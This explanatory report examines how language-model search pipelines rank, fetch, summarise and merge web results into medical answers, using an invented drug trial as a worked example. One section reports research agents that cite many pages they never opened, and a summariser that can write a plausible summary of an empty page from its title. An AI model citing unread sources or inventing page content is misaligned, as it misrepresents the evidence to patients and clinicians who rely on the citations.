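# Risks of using language models to rank and summarise web search results as medical evidence

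## How does a web search become a summary of medical evidence?

Large language models are programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. On its own, a model answers a medical question from what it learned in training, which may be outdated or wrong and comes without dependable references. Many services therefore add a web search. The software looks up pages on the question and passes part of what it finds to the model, which then writes an answer with links. A *deep research agent* runs many searches by itself, combines the pages it finds and writes a long report with citations.

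Patients and doctors both use such services. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures of 40 million people a day who use ChatGPT for health questions, and of more than 200 million consultations on OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians. These users receive a few paragraphs and some links. Software selects, shortens and rewords the evidence in several steps between the search and the finished answer, which usually does not show what was left out.

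### One question, from query to answer

Suppose the question is whether an invented drug, X, reduces falls in people over 75, and only one randomised trial (one that assigns people to treatments by chance) has tested this. The trial followed 800 care-home residents over 75 for a year, half on drug X and half on a placebo. In the placebo group 144 of 400 people (36%) fell, compared with 120 of 400 (30%) in the drug group. The risk ratio is 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with a cut in risk of about a third and also with no effect. More people fainted on the drug than on the placebo, and a fifth of the participants left the trial early.

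The software first turns the question into search queries. Their wording matters because "drug X fall prevention benefits" will match different pages from "drug X randomised trial falls". Agents often send several queries at once. *DEEPMED* (2026) describes a medical deep research agent whose search tool takes up to five queries at a time.

The search engine returns a list of results for each query. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines each result as a title, a web address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). For drug X, the list might include a pharmacy's product page, two news stories, an old observational study and, below them, the trial report.

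In the *ranking step*, a language model orders the results by how well they seem to answer the question, usually from titles and snippets. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes an agent of this kind, in which a model picks the addresses to visit before the software opens any pages. The system then keeps only a certain number of the top results, called the *cut-off*. In the experiments in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), each ranking model ordered 30 results, and the agent received the first five from the conventional models. With that cut-off, the agent would not read a trial report in seventh place unless a later query found it again.

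Five search results can all be relevant and still make a poor set. Liu and colleagues give the example of a search on how to treat depression. All five pages are about depression, but two repeat each other on psychotherapy, one of those two comes from a source without authority, and none covers self-regulation, another kind of treatment.

The *fetching step* downloads the chosen pages and turns them into plain text. According to Yu and colleagues, it fails when the link is dead, the site blocks automated visitors, or the software cannot process the content. Partial failures are harder to notice. *Tessera* (2026), a study of question answering over Wikipedia, found that facts from tables often lose their labels. For drug X, the text would then contain the numbers 120 and 144 without showing which group took the drug.

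Next, a language model, often smaller and cheaper than the one that writes the answer, condenses each page into a *page summary*. It might summarise the trial report as "A randomised trial found that drug X reduced falls in older adults (30% versus 36%)." Both percentages are right, but the summary omits the care homes, the confidence interval, the fainting and the dropouts.

The *merging step* combines this summary with four others. The final answer, produced without any made-up numbers, reads "Studies show that drug X reduces falls in people over 75" and links to a real trial.

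### Two systems that work this way

Jung and colleagues built a test harness, a controlled set-up for running models on the same task with the same tools. Their questions come from systematic reviews published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research, and the reviewers' conclusions serve as the reference answers. The model being tested can search Google or open-access papers, and it can open web pages. Each search returns ten results unless the model requests more. When the model opens a page, a second, smaller model, gpt-5-mini, condenses the text before passing it on. The researchers chose this design because raw pages can fill a model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), and they describe it as common practice. They acknowledge that it makes the results depend on a second model. The resulting conclusions were often incomplete or inconsistent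 with the reviews.

The instructions for that smaller model sensibly require it to preserve numbers, definitions, limitations and conclusions. They include the text of the page but not the question, so the model cannot infer that the participants' age matters more to this reader than the sponsor's name. The agent in *DEEPMED* has a tool that can take a goal along with the web address. That should help with relevance, though a summary written for the goal "effect on falls" may well leave out the fainting.

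MS-Agent, an open-source deep research agent, divides the work among more parts. In the version tested in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a searcher running on GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the system, summarises each page and picks out key excerpts. A researcher on GPT-5 mini turns these into evidence notes, a reporter on the same model drafts the report chapter by chapter, and an orchestrator on the full GPT-5 plans the work and edits the result. ModelScope, the project that publishes MS-Agent, describes a similar loop in its *Deep Research* documentation. The cycle of query writing, searching, compression and reporting repeats until the agent reaches a set depth or runs out of questions.

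In such a system, the wording of the drug X finding can change four times before anyone sees it. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, and the parts they tested make errors at widely different rates. The searcher also receives at most 50,000 characters of a page, roughly 8,000 English words. That covers many journal articles but not a long review or a regulator's assessment, and text past the limit never reaches the summary.

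### What has to survive

A doctor cannot do much with "drug X reduces falls". Reviewers usually frame a question about treatment by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO for short), and an answer needs the same parts. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, set out what a short table of results must contain. The invented trial would fill it like this:

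| What the reader needs | The trial of drug X | If it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Population and setting | Care-home residents over 75 | The result seems to cover people living at home |
| Comparison | Placebo | The drug seems better than exercise or other care |
| Outcomes, harms included | Falls within a year; fainting | Only the benefit remains |
| Size of effect | 30 in 100 fall instead of 36; risk ratio 0.83 | A small gain can pass for a large one |
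| Uncertainty | Interval from 0.68 to 1.02 | "No effect" drops out of the picture |
| Design and amount of evidence | One randomised trial, 800 people | "Studies show" |
| Certainty of evidence | Low | "May reduce" becomes "reduces" |

The size of an effect should be reported in both relative and absolute terms. Schünemann and colleagues show that with a risk ratio of 0.75, a risk of 80% falls to 60%, a reduction of 20 percentage points, but a risk of 20% falls only to 15%. If a summary says "cuts the risk by a quarter" but omits the starting risk, the reader can't tell which case applies.

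*Certainty of evidence* means how confident reviewers are that a measured effect is close to the true one. Cochrane rates it with a scheme called GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from other studies usually starts at low, because people who take a drug by choice or on advice may differ from those who do not. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, unexplained disagreement between studies, a mismatch between the studies and the question, too little data, and signs that unfavourable results were not published. The evidence for Drug X would start at high, drop one level for the participants who left and another for the wide interval, and end at low. In training slides, Cochrane (2021) explains that low certainty means the true effect may differ substantially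 from the estimate.

Each certainty rating applies to one outcome, not to a study or a web page. In one of the handbook's examples, on compression stockings for long flights, the evidence is high-certainty for symptomless blood clots, moderate for clots in surface veins and low for swelling. A single rating for the whole page would be wrong for at least two of these outcomes.

Reviewers also use a set phrase for each level of certainty. In *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of reviews, a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate certainty, "may reduce" it at low certainty, and has "very uncertain" effects at very low certainty. An editor who cuts "may" as padding raises the stated certainty by two levels, from low to high.

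### Why a search is not a systematic review

A web search and a systematic review both gather studies on a question, but they select them by different rules. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) describes a systematic review as an attempt to collate all the evidence that fits criteria fixed in advance. The reviewers write a protocol before they know the results, and they plan searches that do not exclude studies because of their language or because they are unpublished. At least two people independently select the studies, extract the data and rate the certainty of the evidence. Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone.

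All this is meant to prevent bias in the choice of studies. Under a protocol, a trial that found no effect is included on the same terms as one with a striking result, provided both meet the criteria. A ranking with a cut-off of five keeps only the five results that look most like good answers. An agent also decides during the search when to stop, and Yu and colleagues list stopping before the evidence is complete among the typical errors of search agents.

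A search takes minutes, while a review can take months or years. The search may also find a trial that came out after the last review. Often the best source it can find is an existing review. Jung and colleagues had to block Cochrane's reviews in their strictest tests, because agents otherwise retrieved the published conclusion instead of working one out from the studies. A patient would be better off with the published conclusion, provided that the page summary reports it accurately.

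### Dropped, distorted, over-weighted

Evidence is *dropped* when it never reaches the answer. The trial report can rank below the cut-off or be on a page that will not load. The report can also be retrieved but its finding on fainting left out. A loss that happens in a summary is usually called an *omission*.

Evidence is *distorted* when its meaning changes between the source and the answer. For example, "care-home residents" becomes "people over 75", or "may reduce" becomes "reduces". Many distortions begin as small omissions. If a summary leaves out the confidence interval, an uncertain result looks firm even though every remaining word is accurate.

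Evidence is *over-weighted* when it influences the answer more than its quality warrants. Suppose four of the five pages about drug X are news stories based on one press release. The merging step receives four summaries that agree and one cautious trial report. Every sentence in the answer could be accurate, including "most sources agree", but the answer would still misrepresent the evidence because the four stories share one source.

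These failures need different checks, and checking whether a summary is faithful also differs from checking whether it is true. A summary is *faithful* if its source supports it. If the pharmacy's page claims that drug X halves the risk of falling, a summary that repeats the claim is faithful, but the evidence from the invented trial does not justify the claim. A model may also add a correct warning about alcohol that is not on the page. That warning is an *unsupported claim*, even though it is true.

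Studies of these systems measure either whether the output matches its source text or whether it is true, so their figures are easy to misread. Hirsch and colleagues test each part of an agent against the text it received, which they assume is correct for the purpose of the test. A part can therefore pass while repeating an error in that text. Jung and colleagues compare the final conclusion with a Cochrane review, which comes closer to testing for truth, provided the review is correct and up to date.

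### How small losses multiply

Each step can look acceptable on its own. Suppose the trial report gets past the ranking step and the cut-off with a chance of 0.80, the fetching step delivers its key finding intact with a chance of 0.85, the page summary keeps the finding with a chance of 0.80, and the merging step carries it into the answer with a chance of 0.75. These numbers are invented, and the sum assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently of one another:

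0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.408

The finding reaches the answer about 41% of the time, although no step loses it more than a quarter of the time. If the merging step alone improved to keep the finding 95% of the time, the finding would still reach the answer only 52% of the time.

The steps in a real system are probably not independent. A result stated in plain words at the top of a page has better odds at every step than one in a table near the end, so average survival may be higher than the product of the step probabilities, while results in awkward places do much worse. If the finding appears on two pages that succeed or fail separately, the chance that at least one page summary contains it rises from 54% to 79%, and the chance that it reaches the answer rises from 41% to 59%. Repetition therefore helps a well-reported trial, but it also helps any claim that many websites copy.

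Measured losses can be similarly large, at least outside medicine. *Tessera* traced the evidence for 5,883 questions from the supporting Wikipedia page to the model that had to answer. The evidence reached the model for 59.5% of the questions. For another 20.3%, its original wording was missing from the system's stored text, so no ranking could have recovered it. For the remaining fifth, it was lost between storage and the model. Exact word matching may overstate the loss, since a reformatted table counts as missing, but the figures also exclude any loss from summarising or merging, because the chain ended before those steps. Supplying the missing passage that held the answer raised accuracy from 49.1% to 78.5%, while supplying a different passage from the same page changed it by only 2.1 points.

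## What does a language model favour when it ranks search results, and what gets discarded?

The report on the drug X trial can inform the answer only if a language model ranks it above the cut-off. Its rank depends partly on what the report contains and partly on factors unrelated to the trial, such as where the search engine listed it.

### Three ways to rank

A language model can score each result alone, compare results in pairs or order a whole list at once. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) describes how these methods differ in how much computation they need and how strongly input order affects them.

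When the model scores results one at a time, it reads each one with the question and answers yes or no to whether it is relevant. The software turns the probability of that answer into a score, adding it to 1 for a yes and subtracting it from 1 for a no. A yes with a probability of 0.9 scores 1.9, a yes with 0.6 scores 1.6 and a no with 0.9 scores 0.1. Twenty results take twenty calls to the model. The order in which they are supplied hardly matters because the model never sees two together, but this also means it can't detect duplicates. Two copies of one press release get nearly the same score and end up side by side.

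In pairwise ranking, the model picks the more relevant of two results at a time. Each result earns a point for every comparison it wins and half a point for a tie. Comparing every pair takes 190 calls for 20 results and 4,950 for 100, so sorting methods that skip most pairs are common. The choices can also be inconsistent. A model may pick a trial report over a news story, the news story over a pharmacy's page, and the pharmacy's page over the trial report, in which case no ranking agrees with all three choices.

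Ordering the whole list at once takes the fewest calls to the model. The model reads all the results in one prompt and writes out their numbers in a new order. It can compare each result with all the others, but this method is also the most sensitive to the order of the input. Sometimes the model leaves a few results out of its answer. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common repair of adding the missing results at the end in their original order. A result can therefore drop to the bottom without any judgement of its relevance.

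### The sliding window

A long list of results may not fit into one prompt, so the usual solution is a sliding window. The model ranks a group of results at the bottom of the list, then the window moves up by a fixed step and the model ranks the next group, which overlaps with the previous one. For example, there might be 20 results with the trial report in last place, a window of 10 and a step of 5.

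| Window | Places the model reorders | Where the trial report must finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 to 20 | 11 to 15, or the next window misses it |
| 2 | 6 to 15 | 6 to 10, or the next window misses it |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5, if the cut-off is five |

The report must finish in the top half of two successive windows before it can compete for the top at all, and then it must do so a third time. A result that starts in third place takes part only in the last window. If the model puts a good result in the top half of a window 80% of the time, the result from third place survives the cut-off with a chance of 0.80, and the result from last place with a chance of 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 0.51. (Like the earlier calculation for the whole chain, this treats the steps as independent.)

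A model with perfect judgement would always move the five best results into the top five, wherever they started, but it could leave some of the ten best outside the top ten. If all ten start in the bottom half of the list, only five can leave the first window, and the other five stay in places 16 to 20. A system that keeps only the top ten would then discard half of the ten best results, even though the model had made no mistake. The step limits how many results can move up from each window. Qiao and colleagues used a window of 20 and a step of 10. On a list of 100, that makes nine windows, and the result that starts last must finish in the top half of each of the first eight to reach the ninth, which decides the top places.

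### Relevance is not quality of evidence

Developers generally instruct these models to judge only relevance. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) borrows the prompt for its experiments on publication dates from an existing ranking system, and that prompt tells the model to rank by relevance to the query. The prompt in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (Arat and Sefer, 2026) lists relevance as the only goal. Neither prompt mentions how the information on a page was obtained. The usual tests of ranking models also score them on relevance, so a model can do very well without distinguishing a clinical trial from an advertisement.

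A result is relevant if it is about the question, whether or not it is true. The news story "Drug X cuts falls in over-75s" is about as relevant to the question on drug X as a page can be. The trial report might be titled "Twelve-month outcomes of [chemical name] in long-term care", with a snippet from the start of the abstract about how common falls are in old age. The title and snippet don't show that the trial was randomised, had 800 participants or compared the drug with a placebo. A model told to rank by relevance is therefore following its instructions if it puts the news story first.

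Even a full abstract often leaves such things open. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) had models judge titles and abstracts that were typically 240 to 310 words long, several times the length of a snippet. They still had to specify what a model should do when the text did not give the population, the comparison or the study design. More information does not guarantee a strict judgement either. For a review of hernia prevention in humans, one of their models, Llama 3.1, accepted a study in rodents on the grounds that it might offer insights relevant to people. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected the same study because rodents are not humans.

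### The order in which results arrive

A ranking should not depend on the order in which the model reads the results. Qiao and colleagues tested this with general web queries, not medical ones. For each query, they took 20 passages retrieved by a search program and put the relevant one in every position from 1 to 20. Three existing ranking models did worse when the relevant passage came later in the list. The researchers suspect this is partly because language models tend to give more weight to text near the beginning of their input, and partly because the relevant passages in the training examples were usually near the top, since a search engine had already sorted them.

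To measure the effect in ordinary use, they compared the search program's own order with a random one on ten sets of queries. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten. Random order lowered the average score of one model, First, from 51.6 to 49.8, and that of another, RankZephyr, from 51.1 to 49.8. Most of the queries were not medical, but on one set, about COVID-19 research, First fell from 79.0 to 76.4. These losses are modest, and training seems to be the reason. A version trained without shuffling its examples fell from 50.2 to 40.3. The researchers' own ranker, trained on examples in which each passage appeared equally often in all parts of the list, lost only 0.4 points, but it did worse than the older models when the relevant passage was already in the top three.

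A language model's preference for early results does little harm if the search engine has put the best evidence first, but in medicine it may not have. For example, a relevant trial report might start in fifteenth place because it uses the term "long-term care" where the patient typed "over 75". The model's bias then makes the report even less likely to be used.

The bias also does not always run in the same direction. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three small models recommend films and books, and gave them each list in 20 different orders. Items placed early in the list were at a disadvantage, at least in the model and film data for which they plotted the effect. With lists of 25 items, two rankings of the same list put 15% to 21% of pairs in opposite order on average. The correction method that scored highest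 at getting relevant items into the top five produced the least consistent rankings, so a good relevance score does not show that a ranking is stable. The most consistent method repeatedly picked the best item, removed it and shuffled the rest. It reduced the share of reversed pairs to between 8% and 12%, but needed 25 passes through the model instead of one.

### Dates

Fang and colleagues tested whether a date alone can change a passage's rank, again using general web queries rather than medical ones. They had seven models from 2023 and 2024 rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then added an invented publication date to the start of every passage. The passage ranked first was dated 1 January 1926, the second a year later, and so on to 1 January 2025 for the last. When the models ranked the dated passages, the average date in the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years later than in the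 original order, depending on the model and the set of queries.

These figures probably overstate the effect. Before the second ranking, the top ten had the ten oldest dates, so anything that moved into it made the group newer, whatever the reason for the move. Some movement was likely anyway, because the second ranking started from the order the first had produced. The researchers report no second ranking without dates, which would have shown how much of the shift came from ranking twice. Their finding that the bottom of the list grew older in this test has the same weakness.

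Their test with pairs is better evidence. Four of the models chose between two passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. The software then dated the chosen passage 1 January 1980 and the other 1 January 2025, and the model chose again with the passages in the same order. Qwen2.5-72B reversed 8.9% of its choices, Qwen2.5-7B 12.1%, LLaMA3-70B 21.0% and LLaMA3-8B 25.2%. Some of these reversals may come from the added text itself, since the test never gave both passages the same date. The 45-year gap is also extreme.

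The date on a web page often marks the last edit, and Fang and colleagues note that most edits are minor. A pharmacy that corrects a spelling mistake may get today's date on its page about drug X, while the trial report keeps its publication year. A newer page can still be the better one, for example when it reports a trial published after the older page was written.

### Eight documents on one subject

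Arat and Sefer looked at which documents a model picks when all of them are on topic. They used 345 groups of news articles, rather than medical ones, compiled by professional editors, and cut each group down to eight extracts of 600 characters. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5-mini all received the extracts in the same shuffled order. Two simple formulas, BM25 and MMR, also ranked the extracts for comparison. BM25 scores a document by how well its words match those of the query. To favour variety, MMR starts from the BM25 score and marks a document down if it resembles one already chosen.

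The models differed in how much their top-ranked extracts repeated one another. The extracts in GPT-5-mini's top three overlapped more than those in MMR's, by 0.016 on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words). On a measure of similarity in meaning, the difference was 0.044. Llama showed no such tendency, and its top five overlapped slightly less than BM25's, by 0.009, although nobody had instructed it to avoid repetition. Qwen fell between the two models.

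All three models also covered fewer of the query's words than the two formulas did, by 5 to 9 percentage points with three documents and 2 to 5 points with five. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because BM25 works by matching the query's words. When Arat and Sefer instead counted words from the editor's summary of the whole group, the gap shrank to less than one point.

These effects are small, which is unsurprising because articles about one event share so much of their content. They show that the amount of repetition can change when a developer replaces one model with another, but not that language models generally fill the top places with copies. Repetition could do more harm on a medical question than in the news, because every copy above the cut-off takes a place that a page about side effects might have had.

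### The cut-off as a decision to exclude

Reviewers who screen studies for a systematic review exclude a study for a reason, such as the wrong population. If the abstract leaves room for doubt, they normally keep the study and read the full text. A cut-off that keeps only the top five search results excludes the sixth whatever it contains, and nobody records a reason.

A cut-off also sets the number of results to keep before anyone knows how many studies are relevant. The five reviews that Looareesuwan and colleagues used had between 20 and 70 eligible studies each. Keeping only five results would discard at least 15 studies from the smallest review and 65 from the largest, even if the ranking were perfect. Further queries can recover some of these. Five queries with five results each give up to 25 pages, and one of those pages may be a systematic review that covers most of the studies. For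 a question with a single trial, like the one about drug X, five results are enough if the model recognises the trial.

Medical researchers have measured how well language models recognise eligible studies in a related task, screening titles and abstracts for a systematic review. The model judges each study against stated criteria, and the researchers compare its decisions with those of human reviewers.

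### How many eligible studies do models miss?

What a language model keeps or discards depends heavily on its instructions. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) tested 515 prompts on three models from 2024 and compared the models' selections with four published reviews, on depression, diabetes, the ventilation of premature babies and orthodontic screws. The models missed an average of 16.4% of the studies in the reviews, ranging from 1.2% with the best prompt to 64.4% with the worst.

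The models missed the fewest eligible studies when the prompt contained only the sentence "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and instructions on the format of the answer. They missed almost none because they kept almost everything, including 91% of the studies that did not belong in the review. When Adam and colleagues added the review's own criteria to the prompt, the models excluded more unsuitable studies, but the share of eligible studies they missed rose by 4.7 percentage points. Even with the prompt that best balanced finding eligible studies and excluding the rest, the models missed 27.8% of eligible studies.

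The choice of model mattered less in these tests, and the largest was not the best. Llama 3 missed 20.5% of the eligible studies with 8 billion parameters and 12.3% with 70 billion, while Mistral Large, with 123 billion, missed 16.6%. The models missed 19.5% when given only titles and 13.4% when given abstracts. Adam and colleagues compare this with a 2020 randomised trial in which 280 people screened abstracts. A single reviewer in that trial also missed 13.4%, but wrongly kept only 21% of the unsuitable studies, compared with 69% for the models. Two reviewers working together missed 2.5%.

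Models can do much better with careful preparation. Looareesuwan and colleagues designed their prompts to miss no eligible studies, and refined them for each review using five example studies and help from the reviewers. The crucial rule was that if the abstract did not mention a criterion, the model had to assume that the full text might meet it. The model could reject a study only if the abstract plainly contradicted a criterion. The table shows how many eligible studies each model missed.

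| Subject of the review | Eligible studies | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh to prevent hernias | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Antiviral drugs after kidney transplants | 21 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Drugs to prevent osteoporotic fractures | 44 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| High- against moderate-intensity statins | 30 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Cost-effectiveness of heart failure drugs | 68 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
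| All five | 181 | 2 (1.1%) | 5 (2.8%) | 33 (18.2%) |

The same rule applied to all three models, but Qwen missed more than ten times as many studies as Gemini. The reference is slightly weaker for two of the five reviews, because one person made the initial selection and senior colleagues then checked it.

For the full texts, the researchers reversed the rule and told the models to exclude a study if a detail was missing or unclear. On the statin review, Gemini had missed none of the 30 eligible studies when it screened abstracts, but it missed between three and five, depending on the run, when it screened full texts. The second prompt differed in other ways too, but the result fits the pattern Adam and colleagues found, in which strict instructions lead models to miss eligible studies, even when they have more to read.

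Other tests gave results within this range. In *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (2025), which covered five clinical questions, GPT-4o missed 15% of the eligible publications, Llama 3.3 70B missed 12%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 6% each. There were few eligible publications, so the true figure for GPT-4o could be anywhere from 6% to 33%. For *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* (2026), a review on brittle bone disease, GPT-4o was told to keep every "maybe" and found all 13 eligible studies, but it also kept 96 others. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (2025), small models with similarly cautious prompts could also find every eligible study, but they too kept many irrelevant records.

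The low miss rates in these studies depend on the models being allowed to keep doubtful records. Gemini kept 824 of 10,819 records to find 179 of the 181 eligible studies, or four to five records for each study it found. A ranking step that keeps only five results cannot include as many doubtful ones. It also works from less text than an abstract, and nobody has tuned its prompt to the question. The screening figures are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well a model would select web search results. The models tested came out between 2023 and early 2025, and current ones may well judge an abstract better, but the cut-off would still limit how many results they could keep.

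### Ranking by level of evidence

If relevance alone is the wrong criterion, a system can add the quality of the evidence to the score. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, do this by multiplication:

score = level of evidence × fit of the text type × (1 + α × usefulness)

The level of evidence runs from 9 for systematic reviews and 8 for randomised trials down to 1 for expert opinion. The second factor is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the type of text, such as a definition or a description of steps, suits the kind of question. Usefulness measures how much a document helps a small language model predict a reference answer, and α sets how much usefulness counts.

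Suppose α is 1. If the trial report on drug X has a level of 8, a fit of 0.5 and a usefulness of 0.4, it scores 8 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 5.6. A news story that ranks as expert opinion, with a fit of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.8, scores 1 × 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. The trial ranks higher even though the news story has better fit and usefulness. A drawback of multiplication is that one low factor can greatly reduce the whole score. A systematic review with a fit of only 0.1 and a usefulness of 0.4 scores 9 × 0.1 × 1.4 = 1.26, which puts it below the news story.

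The level depends on the type of study, so a badly run trial gets the same level, 8, as a good one. When two documents contradict each other, the system drops the one with the lower level, which would be a mistake if a large new trial contradicted an outdated review. The reference answer also comes from a language model, because the true answer isn't available when the system is in use. If that answer is wrong, documents that support the error count as useful. The calculation applies only to documents that have already passed a first ranking by relevance.

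*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how each study was carried out. The system gives an article 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent, so its preference for new articles is deliberate. A language model then judges the methods, using questions about randomisation, missing data and blinding (whether participants and staff knew who received which treatment), among others. The system also measures how well the people, treatment and outcomes in the study fit the patient in the question. The final score is the reliability score squared, multiplied by this measure of fit, so if two articles fit the patient equally well, one with twice the reliability score gets four times the final score.

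Between these steps, the system removes articles whose findings conflict with the rest, unless their reliability is high enough. Reviewers would instead keep such studies and lower the certainty rating. Removing them before the model writes its answer makes the evidence look more certain than it is.

Both teams measured the share of medical examination questions that a model answered correctly. Lu and colleagues first gave four models the documents from a plain search, then added their ranking step. Average accuracy on five sets of questions rose from 48.4% to 56.3% for the weakest model and from 70.6% to 75.1% for the strongest. The other two gained 2.8 and 1.0 percentage points. Lu and colleagues tested the three ranking factors only together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the level of evidence and how much from the fit or usefulness of the text.

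*META-RAG* compared models' answers with and without retrieved articles on 5,000 questions. The largest model tested, Qwen2.5 32B, answered 62.1% correctly from memory. Its accuracy fell to 60.3% with articles in random order from the search and to 60.2% with articles it had ranked itself, but rose to 64.3% with the paper's new ranking. Badly chosen evidence was therefore worse than none. The smallest models gained little or nothing from the articles. One with 1.5 billion parameters did best without any, at 35.1% against 30.8% with the new ranking.

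Sun and colleagues also tested their system with one part removed at a time. With every part in place, the model they used for this test was 44.0% accurate. Accuracy fell to 40.0% without the reliability score, 38.7% without the removal of dissenting articles, and 34.7% without the comparison with the patient. The test used at most 300 questions, so the four-point drop without the reliability score could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a sound study of the wrong patients may be less useful than its reliability score implies.

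A model can answer a multiple-choice examination question correctly using a poor source, from memory or by luck, so higher accuracy does not prove that the ranking chose better evidence. A more direct test would compare the software's scores with experienced reviewers' appraisals of the same studies.

Lu and colleagues' system searched a closed collection of about 1.1 million papers, reference entries, book sections and guidelines. Sun and colleagues' system searched over four million articles from PubMed, a database of medical literature whose records state the type of publication. Neither searched the open web, where ordinary search results don't include that information. To score the trial of drug X as a trial, a web-based system would have to guess the design from the title and snippet, look the article up in a database, or open the page before ranking it.

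## What is lost or changed between a web page and its summary?

Even if the report on the drug X trial ranks above the cut-off, the fetching step can lose much of it before the summarising model receives any text.

### Pages that agents cite but never open

An agent can cite a page without opening it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, logged what two agents did while writing reports on 65 research questions, none of them medical. The agent running on GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and the one running on Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). The Luna agent worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words.

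### Pages that arrive without their content

A web server answers each page request with a status code, and 200 means success. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) measured how often a "successful" download lacks the page's main content. In October 2026, a simple download program requested 7,293 pages. About 60% came back with status 200, and 20.9% of those were unusable. Some contained only a menu and an empty frame that a browser would have filled in by running scripts. Others were tests to keep out bots, notices of refusal, or the site's home page in place of the article. A language model judged which pages were unusable, and it was probably a little too strict. When part of the sample was reviewed more closely, the estimate for that part fell from 25.5% to 20.0%.

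The most relevant part of the sample is the 4,795 pages that earlier AI systems had cited in answers to experts' questions. Servers openly refused 25.7% of the requests for these pages. They returned a success code (status 200) for 52.1%, but 23.2% of those responses were unusable, so the program got usable text from only about 40% of the cited pages. Some of the others no longer existed. Bot tests and refusals sent with a success code came mainly from four hosts, three of them journal publishers (MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer). In one part of the sample, 35 of 36 MDPI pages were unusable. A trial report can therefore be free to read in a browser but unavailable to software. All requests came from one location, and a service that has agreements with publishers may do better.

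Loading each page in a full browser recovered the content of three-quarters of the empty frames, but the median page took 19.7 seconds instead of 1.6. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a collection that used a full browser from the start and still retrieved only 58.3% of 396,670 addresses cited by language models with web search. The main obstacles were scripts, bot blocking and formats such as PDF, in which many clinical guidelines appear. Retrieval succeeded most often for news sites, while forums fell from 16.6% of all sources to 8.6% of those retrieved, so failed downloads change the mix of evidence as well as its amount.

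That change may favour less reliable sites. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that among news sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of sites known for misinformation. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Many of these crawlers gather training data and do not fetch pages to answer a user's question, and medical publishers may behave differently from news sites. But if the journal blocks the software and the pharmacy does not, the answer on drug X will rest on the pharmacy's page.

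A summarising model may fail to detect that a page is empty. Zhang used one model, Qwen3-32B, to classify the responses, and it identified only a third of the empty frames. If such a frame includes the trial's title, a model could write a plausible summary from the title and its training data. Simple rules worked better. One combination flagged a page if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, redirected to the home page, or resembled the site's response to a nonexistent address. It caught 86% of the unusable responses, or 79% excluding the made-up addresses in the test, and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good ones.

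### When only the abstract is free

Many journals charge for the full article but not for the abstract. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026, *Trial Files*), who make a newsletter that summarises new trials for doctors, worked from abstracts because the full articles were typically behind a paywall.

Abstracts often leave out harms. *Spin on adverse effects in abstracts of systematic reviews of orthodontic interventions* cites a count by Junqueira and colleagues, who found harms mentioned in 47% of 552 trial abstracts published before a guideline on reporting harms and in 54% of 1,201 published after it. If the abstract of the drug X trial left out the fainting, an accurate summary of that abstract would leave it out too. Full articles are better but still incomplete. In a review of 133 trial reports from general medical journals, cited in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, 89% mentioned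 adverse events, but 27% gave no information on severe ones and 48% gave none on patients who withdrew because of adverse events.

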